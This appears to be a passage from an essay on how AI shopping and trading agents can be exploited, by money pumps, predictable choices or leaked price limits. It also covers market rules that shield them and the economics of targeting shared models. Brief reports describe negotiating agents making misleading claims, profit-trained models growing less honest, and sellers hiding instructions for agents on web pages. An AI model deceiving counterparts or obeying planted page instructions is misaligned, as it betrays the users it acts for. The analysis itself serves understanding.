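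Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each act by what it would cause and treats as fixed whatever the act can't change. The boxes' contents are already fixed, so the buyer asks how likely each box is to be full. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 is full with credence p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with credence p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box is worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 to him, so he buys it, expecting a profit of at least $0.50.

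But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left it empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses $0.25 to the seller.

The buyer's credences are consistent. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to choose either box, and that the seller always expects him to buy something. If he buys box 1, it is full with probability 0.25, and if he buys box 2, box 1 is full with probability 0.75. These average to an overall credence of 0.5 that box 1 is full. He also wants nothing but money and maximizes his expected utility. Causal decision theory has him use the 0.5, so he buys a box, although he knows that his credence that it is full will drop to 0.25 as soon as he has paid. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, has him use the 0.25, so he buys nothing.

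Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday the seller offers, for $0.20, not to bring the boxes on Tuesday. The buyer knows he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The scheme can satisfy Gustafsson's rule that an exploiter must not know more than the victim. A third party can make the predictions and fill the boxes, and the seller can pass the boxes on without looking inside.

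### Ways out for the buyer

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy, so defenders of causal decision theory can't escape the problem just by denying that anybody could predict the buyer that well. The buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so a random guess is right half the time, and the seller can profit from any accuracy above that by putting in less money. With 55% accuracy she can put $2.10 in a box. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Many people are at least this predictable. An online rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

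The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller fills one box and can't foresee the toss, the buyer gains $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory gives the buyer no more reason to toss than expected-utility theory gave the evader, since tossing is never better than buying the better box. A seller who can see the buyer take out the coin could also empty both boxes as a punishment.

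Another defence is that the theory was never meant for such cases, so it is unfair to test it on them. But computer programs are predictable, and their designers need a theory that gives them good advice.

Some defenders would modify the theory. A buyer who follows whatever policy he would have chosen in advance refuses to pay the $0.20 on Monday, but he still buys a box if the boxes are the only decision he faces. A buyer who holds several sets of credences, and judges each box by the set that makes it look worst, refuses all the boxes. He is incoherent in the strict sense, because expected-utility theory requires a single set of credences, and his incoherence saves him money.

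The buyer in the example is also indifferent to risk. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) discusses a very similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells and concludes that causal decision theory recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral agents. A risk-averse buyer can take the safe option. However, a better predictor can make the gamble more tempting. With 90% accuracy, the seller still profits if she puts just under $10 in a box, and the buyer then sees at least an even chance of getting nearly $10 for $1.

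Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the case as devastating for the orthodox version of causal decision theory. It also shows that a seller with foresight can profit from a coherent buyer. But foresight isn't sufficient, because even a seller who is certain that an evidential reasoner will refuse both boxes can't make any money from him.

### Erratic prey and stubborn bargainers

Animals play a version of matching pennies when a predator has to aim at where its prey will be. The biologists D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver wrote in "Protean Defence by Prey Animals" (1970) that many species flee in sudden, irregular turns. They argued that the irregularity is itself the defence, because it leaves the predator no pattern to learn. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to primates, including people, in "Protean Primates" (1997). Zigzagging is slower than running straight for the burrow,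 so it helps only against predators that anticipate the prey's movements. Its benefit doesn't depend on whether the prey's preferences are transitive.

Bargainers can gain from being predictable. The economist Thomas Schelling gives an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anybody else, so any price in between would suit both sides. The buyer rules out paying more than $16,000 by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he does, and he lets the seller see the bet. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller knows that he will refuse it, and her best course is to accept $16,000.

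Schelling added that seeming irrational can have the same effect. It is pointless to threaten somebody who doesn't appear to understand threats. Thieves avoid a shopkeeper who is known to chase them even when the goods aren't worth it, but they might rob one who weighs the value of the goods first. A shopkeeper who cares only about money loses by each such chase, and his reputation makes up for this only if thieves can foresee what he will do. An adversary with foresight can therefore reward conduct that looks foolish at the time.

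Predictable agents have the same advantage in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains that agents who take only the second box are easy to predict, and that they reliably get the million when the predictor is 99% accurate. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the money is already there or not, and usually gets $1,000.

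### Programs that read each other

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If they meet only once and can't see each other's plans, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" (2004) considers what happens if each player instead submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Transparency makes cooperation safe here because neither player has to trust the other.

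The arrangement is fragile, because one extra blank line in a program would stop it from matching the other. Oesterheld later proposed a more robust program. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation.

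A program that cooperated with everybody would be just as easy to read, and a cheater would score 5 against it every time. Being easy to read helps a program only when the other player can see that it will retaliate. Reciprocity protected the trained models in Trust-and-Split in much the same way.

### Language models as evaders

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster had six language models play unequal matching pennies, and he also examined why they were so easy to predict. In one version, the matcher got eight times the basic prize for a match on one option, which I will call Top, and twice the basic prize for a match on the other. The evader's prizes didn't change, so the matcher still had to choose each option half the time to keep the evader guessing. When they reasoned first, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their answers, and 96% of people had chosen it in an earlier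 experiment. An evader who foresees this gets two basic prizes a round instead of the 1.5 it would get if both sides played perfectly, and the model gets one instead of 1.875.

Many of the models' answers contained the correct mix, and several models then gave reasons for choosing one action. One noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, wrote "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

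Foster also removed the opponent and told the models what probability to give each choice. When told to choose one option with a probability of two-thirds, models that reasoned nearly always picked it. When the odds were even and the models could see their previous choices, five of the six picked each option about half the time but switched in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could have predicted most of their choices by always expecting a switch.

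A tool that returns random numbers largely fixed this when the models were given the probabilities. In the game itself, each model had to decide whether to use the tool. Google's Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical but in only 7% when Top was worth more, so it kept favouring Top. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that needs no tool. It has the model write out a random string and derive its choice from that, which protected a model against a strong opponent at rock-paper-scissors.

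Predictability hurts players less when they have private information. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had language models play newly invented card games with betting. The models rarely randomized, yet a best response gained only about 0.06 chips a deal against the strongest model and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures assume that the models played the rest of each deal perfectly, so they may be too low. The gains are probably small because a model's bets depend on cards its opponent can't see, which makes even a player who never randomizes hard to read.

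Shadarevian and colleagues also measured the value of foresight by having models play against fixed programs, sometimes showing them the program's full strategy in advance. Seeing the strategy gained the models about 0.7 chips a game. On five games with a known best reply, the researchers scored each model from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. Foresight helped the models that could work out how to use it. GPT-5.4 went from 0.81 to about 1 when it could see the strategy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to about 1, but the older Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 0.53.

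### Reading a price limit

A bargainer can give away a private price limit through the pattern of its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest that her limit is close to $3,000. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction programs inferred the limit to within a small margin about 82% to 83% of the time. When the bargainer added random noise to its offers, mostly in the early rounds, that rate fell to 33–40%, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 97% to 90%.

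Both results would probably be weaker in practice. The simulated bargainers were simple formulas whose offers rose to exactly their limit by the last round, which made the limit easy to infer. The prediction programs had trained only on offers without noise, so they were unprepared for the defence.

Language models can also reveal private facts in conversation. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested models negotiating in groups. Telling them explicitly which facts were sensitive reduced the share they leaked by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

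But an agent that knows its opponent's limit may not profit from it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries, sometimes with only one side knowing both limits. With every model, the uninformed side took most of the gain, between 58% and 70%, although game theory predicts that the informed side will. It made ambitious offers, and the informed side drifted towards them. The informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but gained nothing by it.

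This agrees with what Cosentino and colleagues found in the car negotiations. It is also a mild version of Schelling's point, since the side that didn't know how much it should concede held out for more. This pattern may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to seek profit, the models became better at bargaining but less honest.

### A copy or a stranger

Anyone who can run the same model as the victim can easily predict its choices. Foster checked how often two copies of a model made the same choice when given the same question. In the game with the large prize, perfect matchers would agree half the time, but copies that reasoned without a random-number tool agreed in at least 90% of pairs. Changing the labels or the order of the options made little difference when one prize was clearly larger, so an exploiter wouldn't need the victim's exact prompt.

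Asking a model to predict its own behavior works much less well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve models misbehaved, for example by abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates.

| Prediction of a model's behavior | Correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| Its own, after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
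| Its own, about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Some evidence suggests that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second to predict the first, and the first did better. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), such a model may succeed just by working out the answer it would give and then describing it. An exploiter with a copy of the model can also get that answer by running the copy.

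An exploiter may be able to practise on a similar model, even a rival company's, almost as usefully as on a copy of the target. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* compared people and models at rock-paper-scissors. Programs fitted to one leading model's play predicted other leading models almost as well as programs fitted to those models did, while a program fitted to people did worse. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar ability agreed on identical prompts more often than models from the same company did.

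### What each adversary selects for

Incoherence and predictability are different weaknesses, and they attract different adversaries.

| Adversary | How it profits | What protects the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Department head with a money pump | Leads the victim round a cycle of swaps | A consistent ranking, or refusing to trade |
| Bookie with a list of credences | Trades at the victim's own prices | Coherent credences, or a wide gap between buying and selling prices |
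| Matcher or predator | Acts on a forecast of the next move | Random or hidden choices |
| Seller of the two boxes | Leaves empty the box she expects to sell | Refusing the offer, or an unpredictable choice |
| Bargainer who looks for a price limit | Holds out until the victim reaches it | Hiding the limit, or a visible commitment |
| Cheater who can read the victim's code | Cheats a program that always cooperates | Code that cooperates only with cooperators |

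The two hypotheses make different predictions about agents that are only incoherent or only predictable, and a money pump works against the first kind but not the second. If Mr. S. keeps his cyclic preferences but tosses a coin before answering each offer, the department head can no longer foresee his answers. He can still repeat each offer until Mr. S. accepts, so he collects every fee at half the speed. If Mr. S. instead ranks the three jobs consistently, the department head can sell him at most two moves up the ranking, even if he can foresee every answer.

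In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, adversaries punish predictability rather than incoherence. An agent that also faces adversaries who exploit incoherence can't simply randomize everything. Even if Mr. S. had consistent preferences, he would sometimes pay to move to a job he likes less if he answered offers by tossing a coin.

Language models could provide a direct test. A random-number tool reduced their losses at matching pennies, but it shouldn't make their stated probabilities add up. Dragonevskiy's training against an imaginary bettor made the probabilities of a claim and its negation more consistent. If exploiters push agents towards coherence and coherence protects them generally, a model trained this way should also lose less at matching pennies. If incoherence and predictability are separate weaknesses, it should keep choosing Top.

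## Which market rules and platform safeguards shield naive AI agents?

If the university banned fees for changing posts, the department head could no longer pump money from Mr. S., although Mr. S.'s preferences would still form a cycle. Market rules can thus protect agents without making them coherent. How much they protect depends on which part of the exploitation they block.

### Undoing the trade

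Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, consumers in the European Union who buy online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, sellers must also let them withdraw through the website where they bought. Britain has the same 14-day period under regulations from 2013. If a shopping agent pays €60 for a lamp when an equally good one costs €40, and its user finds out in time, she can return the lamp and the seller loses the extra €20.

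The right to cancel doesn't cover purchases from private sellers or hotel bookings for fixed dates. It also helps only if the user notices the problem, because an agent that trades in a circle approves of every trade and has no reason to cancel any of them.

Stock exchanges cancel trades whose prices are clearly wrong. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. A program that had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one that had sold it for $17 didn't. A money pump takes only a small fee on each trade, so its trades would never reach such a threshold.

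In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act governs contracts that people and programs make online. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. In Massachusetts, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms, under the state's version of one section of the Act (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*).

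The act also has a rule for mistakes, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. If a person makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program, and the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she can avoid the consequences as long as she reports the error promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a site with no confirmation page can therefore cancel the order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that companies can't remove this right in their contracts, so they have a reason to add confirmation steps.

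The rule covers a person's own slip, but if her agent orders 1,000 by itself, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which may not help. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered mistakes between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market with hardly any offers. The trading firm B2C2's program then sold ether at about 250 times the going rate to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program.

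None of this would help Mr. S. He understood each swap and wanted to make it, so there is no error to correct.

### A ban on decoy orders

In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing, which means placing orders on an exchange with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades on them. The commodities trader Michael Coscia did this for about ten weeks in 2011, using software he had commissioned.

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures. His program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at rising prices just below his, which looked like strong demand. The price rose, his five contracts sold, and the program did the same in reverse to buy five contracts back one price step lower. It cancelled the large orders each time, and the round took about two-thirds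 of a second. Over tens of thousands of repetitions, the program placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

The victims included other trading programs. The programmer testified that he understood the aim was to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The trading firm Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and a witness from XTX Markets estimated its loss in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence, and the appeal court upheld his conviction.

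The losing programs may have been coherent, since treating a large buy order as a sign of demand is sensible as long as most large orders are genuine. Coscia exploited their predictable response to fake orders. To the extent that the ban deters people from faking orders, it protects the programs by making large orders a more reliable sign of demand.

The ban depends on what the trader intended. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The court replied that the law covers only orders that the trader already intends to cancel when placing them, and it found plenty of evidence that Coscia had this intent. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of his small orders led to trades but only 0.08% of his large ones did, and the programmer recalled that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy".

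A trader who trained an agent purely on profit might get the same behavior without asking for it. The trading records would look much like Coscia's, but prosecutors would find it harder to prove that any person had intended to cancel the orders.

### Keeping agents off the site

Some online marketplaces have tried to exclude outside agents. In December 2025, eBay updated its file of instructions for automated visitors to ban agents that try to place orders without human review, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). Such a file can't stop an agent that ignores it. In February 2026, eBay added a similar ban to its user agreement, with exceptions for agents that have its permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares the old and new wording.

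By November 2026, eBay was blocking some agents outright, including Meta's Muse, which one user had relied on for weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*). Amazon excludes outside agents entirely, Target admits them in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. The second-hand clothing site Depop will restrict agents from 1 January 2027 (Morton, 2026, *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*).

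Amazon also went to court against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site, but a federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August.

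The law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), explains why. The act punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person accessing Amazon, because the user's own browser sent every request. The court limited its ruling to this design and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. A contract claim can be a serious threat. The data company hiQ persuaded the same appeals court that copying public LinkedIn pages probably wasn't hacking, then lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

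eBay said in a statement quoted by CX Network that its rules protect buyers and sellers. An agent that can't enter a site can't lose money there, but it also can't compare that site's prices. Competition protects an inconsistent buyer only if she can reach rival sellers, so an agent that four of five marketplaces block is more exposed to the fifth. The platforms also have their own interests. Amazon has an agent that buys from other shops for its users, and eBay's rules for its checkout pages make an exception for Google's shopping bot.

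Blocking an agent may also send its users to less safe sites. After eBay blocked Muse, the agent sometimes directed people to sites that copied eBay's listings, where eBay can't protect them.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A user can limit the damage in advance by restricting what her agent may do. Payment systems for agents can record those restrictions in a mandate, a statement that the user signs cryptographically so that a seller or bank can check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has one kind of mandate for a general instruction and another for a particular basket of goods at a particular price.

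Suppose several shops sell a pair of running shoes for $80, and the user authorizes her agent to buy one pair for up to $120. An exploiter can take at most $40 from her, however badly the agent bargains. If she limited only the price of each purchase, and not the number of pairs or the total, a money pump could continue until her account was empty.

A limit can also help the seller. If he can read the $120 limit in the mandate, he has no reason to accept less. Bargainers whose offers revealed their price limits likewise gave the other side a target price. A safer design would show him only the final price and proof that the user had authorized it.

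Human approval catches different mistakes. In Anthropic's staff market, agents closed deals without asking anyone, and one bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. He would surely have rejected that purchase if asked, but he would have been less likely to reject a poor price. The average price was $24.18 when a Haiku agent bought from an Opus agent and $18.63 when Opus was on both sides, but participants didn't seem to notice the difference. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents without this kind of human oversight.

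Approval also takes time that the agent was supposed to save. If only purchases above $50 need approval, a seller who knows this can charge $49. The Future of Privacy Forum lists other measures in use, including alerts and logs of what an agent did and why. Someone who read the log could discover a money pump.

### Batches, escrow and reputation

Some markets reduce exploitation by changing how they execute trades. Some blockchain bots, for example, profit by buying just ahead of a user's order. A batch auction would collect all the orders that arrived in, say, one second and fill them at a single price, so a bot that bought and sold in the same batch would gain nothing. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

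Batch auctions protect an agent whose next trade is predictable, but an agent with cyclic preferences could still make each swap in a separate batch and pay a fee every time.

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. The Chinese payment service Alipay began this way in 2004, so that strangers could trade on the shopping site Taobao. Escrow protects buyers from a seller who takes the money and sends nothing, but not from one who charges too much for goods that match their description.

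Reputation gives sellers who want future customers something to lose, provided that buyers can tell real reviews from fake ones. Two small models in Microsoft's simulated market could not tell them apart. A US Federal Trade Commission rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024, and a similar British ban followed in April 2025.

There is little experimental evidence on how well market rules protect AI agents. Experiments that measured a safeguard mostly changed the agent rather than the market. Cosentino and colleagues made negotiators ask for something before conceding, and Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to ignore a product's position, but neither change helped much. A market rule might work better against position bias. If a shop had to shuffle its page for every visit, sellers would share the benefit of the top row evenly, though the agents would still be biased.

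### The law at the end of 2026

American lawyers and companies disagree about how much law already exists for agents that buy and sell. Jodie Kelley, who heads a trade association for payment companies, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that existing principles of consent and liability apply. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) quotes her with approval but asks regulators in some industries to issue clear guidance. Anthropic wrote in April that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

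US law has a settled starting point for deciding whether an agent's purchase can bind its user. It offers much less guidance on who should bear the loss when the agent understood the terms, stayed within its limits and still made a bad bargain.

In the EU and Britain, the right to withdraw from an online purchase doesn't depend on who or what clicked the button, so it should cover much of what agents buy from businesses. Rules against misleading sales practices are a less certain protection, because the test is generally whether a practice would mislead the average consumer, and legislators wrote it with human shoppers in mind. A seller can put instructions on a page where only a program will read them, which wouldn't directly mislead any human. A court might still hold that deceiving the agent deceives its user.

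The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm to people. Talking a shopping agent into overpaying by $5 would fall well below that threshold.

### Outcomes that look rational

If enough of these protections work, agents could stop losing money without becoming any more coherent. Laibson calls the human version pseudo-rationality, where people's resources end up sensibly allocated because of paternalistic policies and not because everyone chose well.

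His example, from work with the economist Itzik Fadlon, is retirement saving. The model has three types of worker. Rational workers plan for their whole lives, passive ones keep whatever saving rate their employer sets, and myopic ones spend everything they can. The government taxes all workers and pays the money back as a pension, while employers choose sensible default saving rates.

Here is a simplified version with no interest. Everyone earns £30,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for another 20, so steady spending would be £20,000 a year throughout. These are the amounts each type spends per year:

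| Type of worker | No pension or default saving: working / retired | £10,000 tax and £20,000 pension: working / retired |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | £20,000 / £20,000 | £20,000 / £20,000 |
| Passive | £30,000 / £0 | £20,000 / £20,000 |
| Myopic | £30,000 / £0 | £20,000 / £20,000 |

With the pension, nobody could tell the three types apart by their spending. In Laibson's model, people want different amounts in retirement, so the policy suits them only on average. But their average spending satisfies the equation that describes a population of rational planners, whatever the mix of types. An economist who checked only that equation would conclude that everybody had planned ahead.

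The differences reappear when the policy changes. If the government halved the tax and the pension, rational workers would save another £5,000 a year. Passive workers would do so only if their employers made it the default. Myopic workers would spend £25,000 a year while working and £10,000 afterwards. Laibson adds that there are clues even without a policy change, because many people retire with no savings they can draw on, and many save at exactly the default rate.

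Similar tests would work on shopping agents. An agent that buys well on a platform with uniform prices and a spending cap may be choosing well, or the platform may be preventing its mistakes. The platform could raise the cap for some users and see whether their agents start paying more for the same goods.

Pseudo-rationality matters to the prediction that losses will make agents coherent. Grace's three routes all end with the agent changing or a better one replacing it, but victims can also complain and get the rules changed instead. Coscia's prosecution protected trading programs without their owners having to rewrite them. A developer whose agents trade only under such protection has fewer losses to learn from, so the agents may remain incoherent for longer.

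### What the shields leave open

One objection is that exploiters will move to whatever the rules still allow. Sellers on eBay, for example, have long been able to shift part of the price into the shipping charge. Laibson describes an experiment in which researchers ran 80 auctions there with different shipping charges. Average revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, with a $3.99 charge, so bidders lowered their bids by only $1.39. A rule that policed only the auction price would have missed the extra $2.60.

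Another experiment tested the effect of disclosing shipping charges in 76 iPod auctions. Each extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's total revenue by an estimated $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout and by $0.66 when it appeared at the top of the page, so disclosure removed about two-fifths of the gain. The bidders were people, and agents that read the whole page might do better.

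The reply is reasonable, but exploiters usually make less profit when they switch tactics. Suppose a seller can take £10 from each customer with one trick or £6 with another, but can't use both on the same person. If a law bans the first trick, he switches to the second and each customer saves £4. If he could use both, he would already be taking £16 from each, and the ban would save them the full £10.

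This reasoning fails if the protection makes another trick more profitable. Laibson cites a study by Ru and Schoar of US credit card companies' mailed offers. When states made unemployment insurance more generous, losing a job was less likely to ruin customers, and the card companies responded by relying more on hidden fees and charges that come later. A spending guarantee for AI agents could have a similar effect, because a seller has more to gain from fooling an agent whose bills are certain to be paid.

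Safeguards can also stop working when the participants change. The RealReal, a second-hand fashion site, holds an item for a shopper who adds it to their cart. According to Apetrei, journalists found in October 2026 that Muse could keep items on hold by repeatedly adding them to a cart. Few people would have the patience to do that for long, so the site had little need for a rule against it before. The RealReal updated its bot defences after the journalists published their report.

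## Will markets full of AI agents contain enough skilled exploiters?

Rules and safeguards leave many weaknesses open, but exploiters will look for them only if AI agents have enough money to be worth the trouble. Until the autumn of 2026, the agents had very little money.

### How much agents spend

Meta released its personal assistant, Muse, on 8 September. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200, as Osmonbekov reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

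On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its rival agents, called Dots, pay for purchases that the user approves by a biometric check (International Business Times, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It opened first to a limited number of American ChatGPT Pro subscribers, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users (송, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, 2026), but the number who let a Dot shop for them must be far smaller.

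AI agents still account for little spending. Stripe, the payment company that handles Muse's purchases, recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Its total payments over the same days in 2025 were $40 billion, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a startup founder who finds the growth "definitely disappointing" and Stripe's economist, who is happy with it. In July, Mastercard cited research that put agents at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. Visa's chief executive expects the business to remain "very small" through 2027 (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*).

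Shopping through AI agents has grown fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts orders across shops that use its fraud prevention, found 197 times as many agent orders over the holiday weekend as in the 2025 season. Agent orders also rose sixteenfold between early September and late November, though Muse's launch and the holidays explain much of that. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a third of the people who shopped through agents that day were doing so for the first time.

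Figures for selling agents are scarcer. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, but those agents are buying. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let shoppers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents.

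### When it pays to look for a weakness

An exploiter has to spend money before earning any. Let g be the extra profit per trade from a weakness and n the number of trades the exploiter can make before somebody fixes it. Exploitation pays if

n × g > S + D + L,

where S is the cost of finding the weakness, D is the expected cost of detection (refunds, fines, lawyers) and L is the profit lost when customers leave.

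Here is an invented example. A seller spends $20,000 to discover that a popular shopping agent will accept a certain kind of bundle at $1.50 more than it should. Ignoring D and L, the seller recovers the $20,000 on the 13,334th trade. This table shows how long that takes, and what the seller has made if the developer fixes the agent after 30 days:

| Trades with the agent per day | Day on which the seller breaks even | Profit if the fix comes after 30 days |
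|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,334th (over 36 years) | −$19,955 |
| 250 | 54th | −$8,750 |
| 1,000 | 14th | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | 2nd | $430,000 |

The first row describes Alan, or anyone else whose weaknesses are unique to him. No seller would spend $20,000 to learn one man's credences about whales in order to make $1.50 a day. The other rows are possible only because millions of people use copies of the same agent. If detection adds $5,000 to the seller's costs and lost business adds $8,000, the seller needs 22,000 trades to break even.

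Actual spending in 2026 is near the bottom of the range where this works. At Forter's average of $218 per order, Stripe's $20 million comes to about 92,000 orders over the four days. The estimate is rough because the two companies' data cover different shops. A seller who received 1% of those orders would have made about $1,400 by exploiting the weakness over the busiest weekend of the year, and would need 14 or 15 such weekends to recover $20,000. If agents spent a hundred times as much, which would still be only about 5% of what Stripe processed that weekend in 2025, the same seller would make almost $140,000 in one weekend.

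The search may also cost much less than $20,000. The small model that learned to beat GPT-5 nano at dividing coins needed about $300 in fees, which a seller earning $1.50 a trade would recover in 200 trades. That game had known rules and a weak victim, so the search might be harder for a real shop. But in software security, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that developing an attack costs mostly the same however many people use the target, so attackers have concentrated on widely used programs. It predicts that AI will cut that cost enough to make obscure targets worth attacking.

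Sellers can also split the cost of finding out what a shopping agent responds to. One firm can do the research and sell the results to a hundred shops at $200 each. Businesses already study the question. The startup Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, and Moore and Moore (2026), in *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, ask what gets a product "found, chosen, and used by agents". Most of this is ordinary marketing, but the same research could uncover an agent's preference for whichever product appears first.

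### One weakness, many victims

Three products, Muse, Grok and ChatGPT, placed 90% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, and Muse alone placed 53%. A seller who found a weakness in Muse could use it on about half of the agents visiting the shop. Agents from different companies may also share some weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports that when one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73% of the time. Those products may have been the best ones, though. The overlap also shrank when the customer had specific needs.

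Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, apply the same arithmetic to cyberattacks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. If the payoff from an attack grows in proportion to the number of agents running on one model, and the cost of the attack stays fixed, a popular enough model becomes an attractive target. They add that each operator has too little reason to invest in prevention, because part of the harm from a compromised agent falls on others. They propose limiting how many agents depend on any one model. Their numbers are illustrative, and an attack that halts a bank's agents is very different from an overpriced bundle, but the incentive to target shared models is similar.

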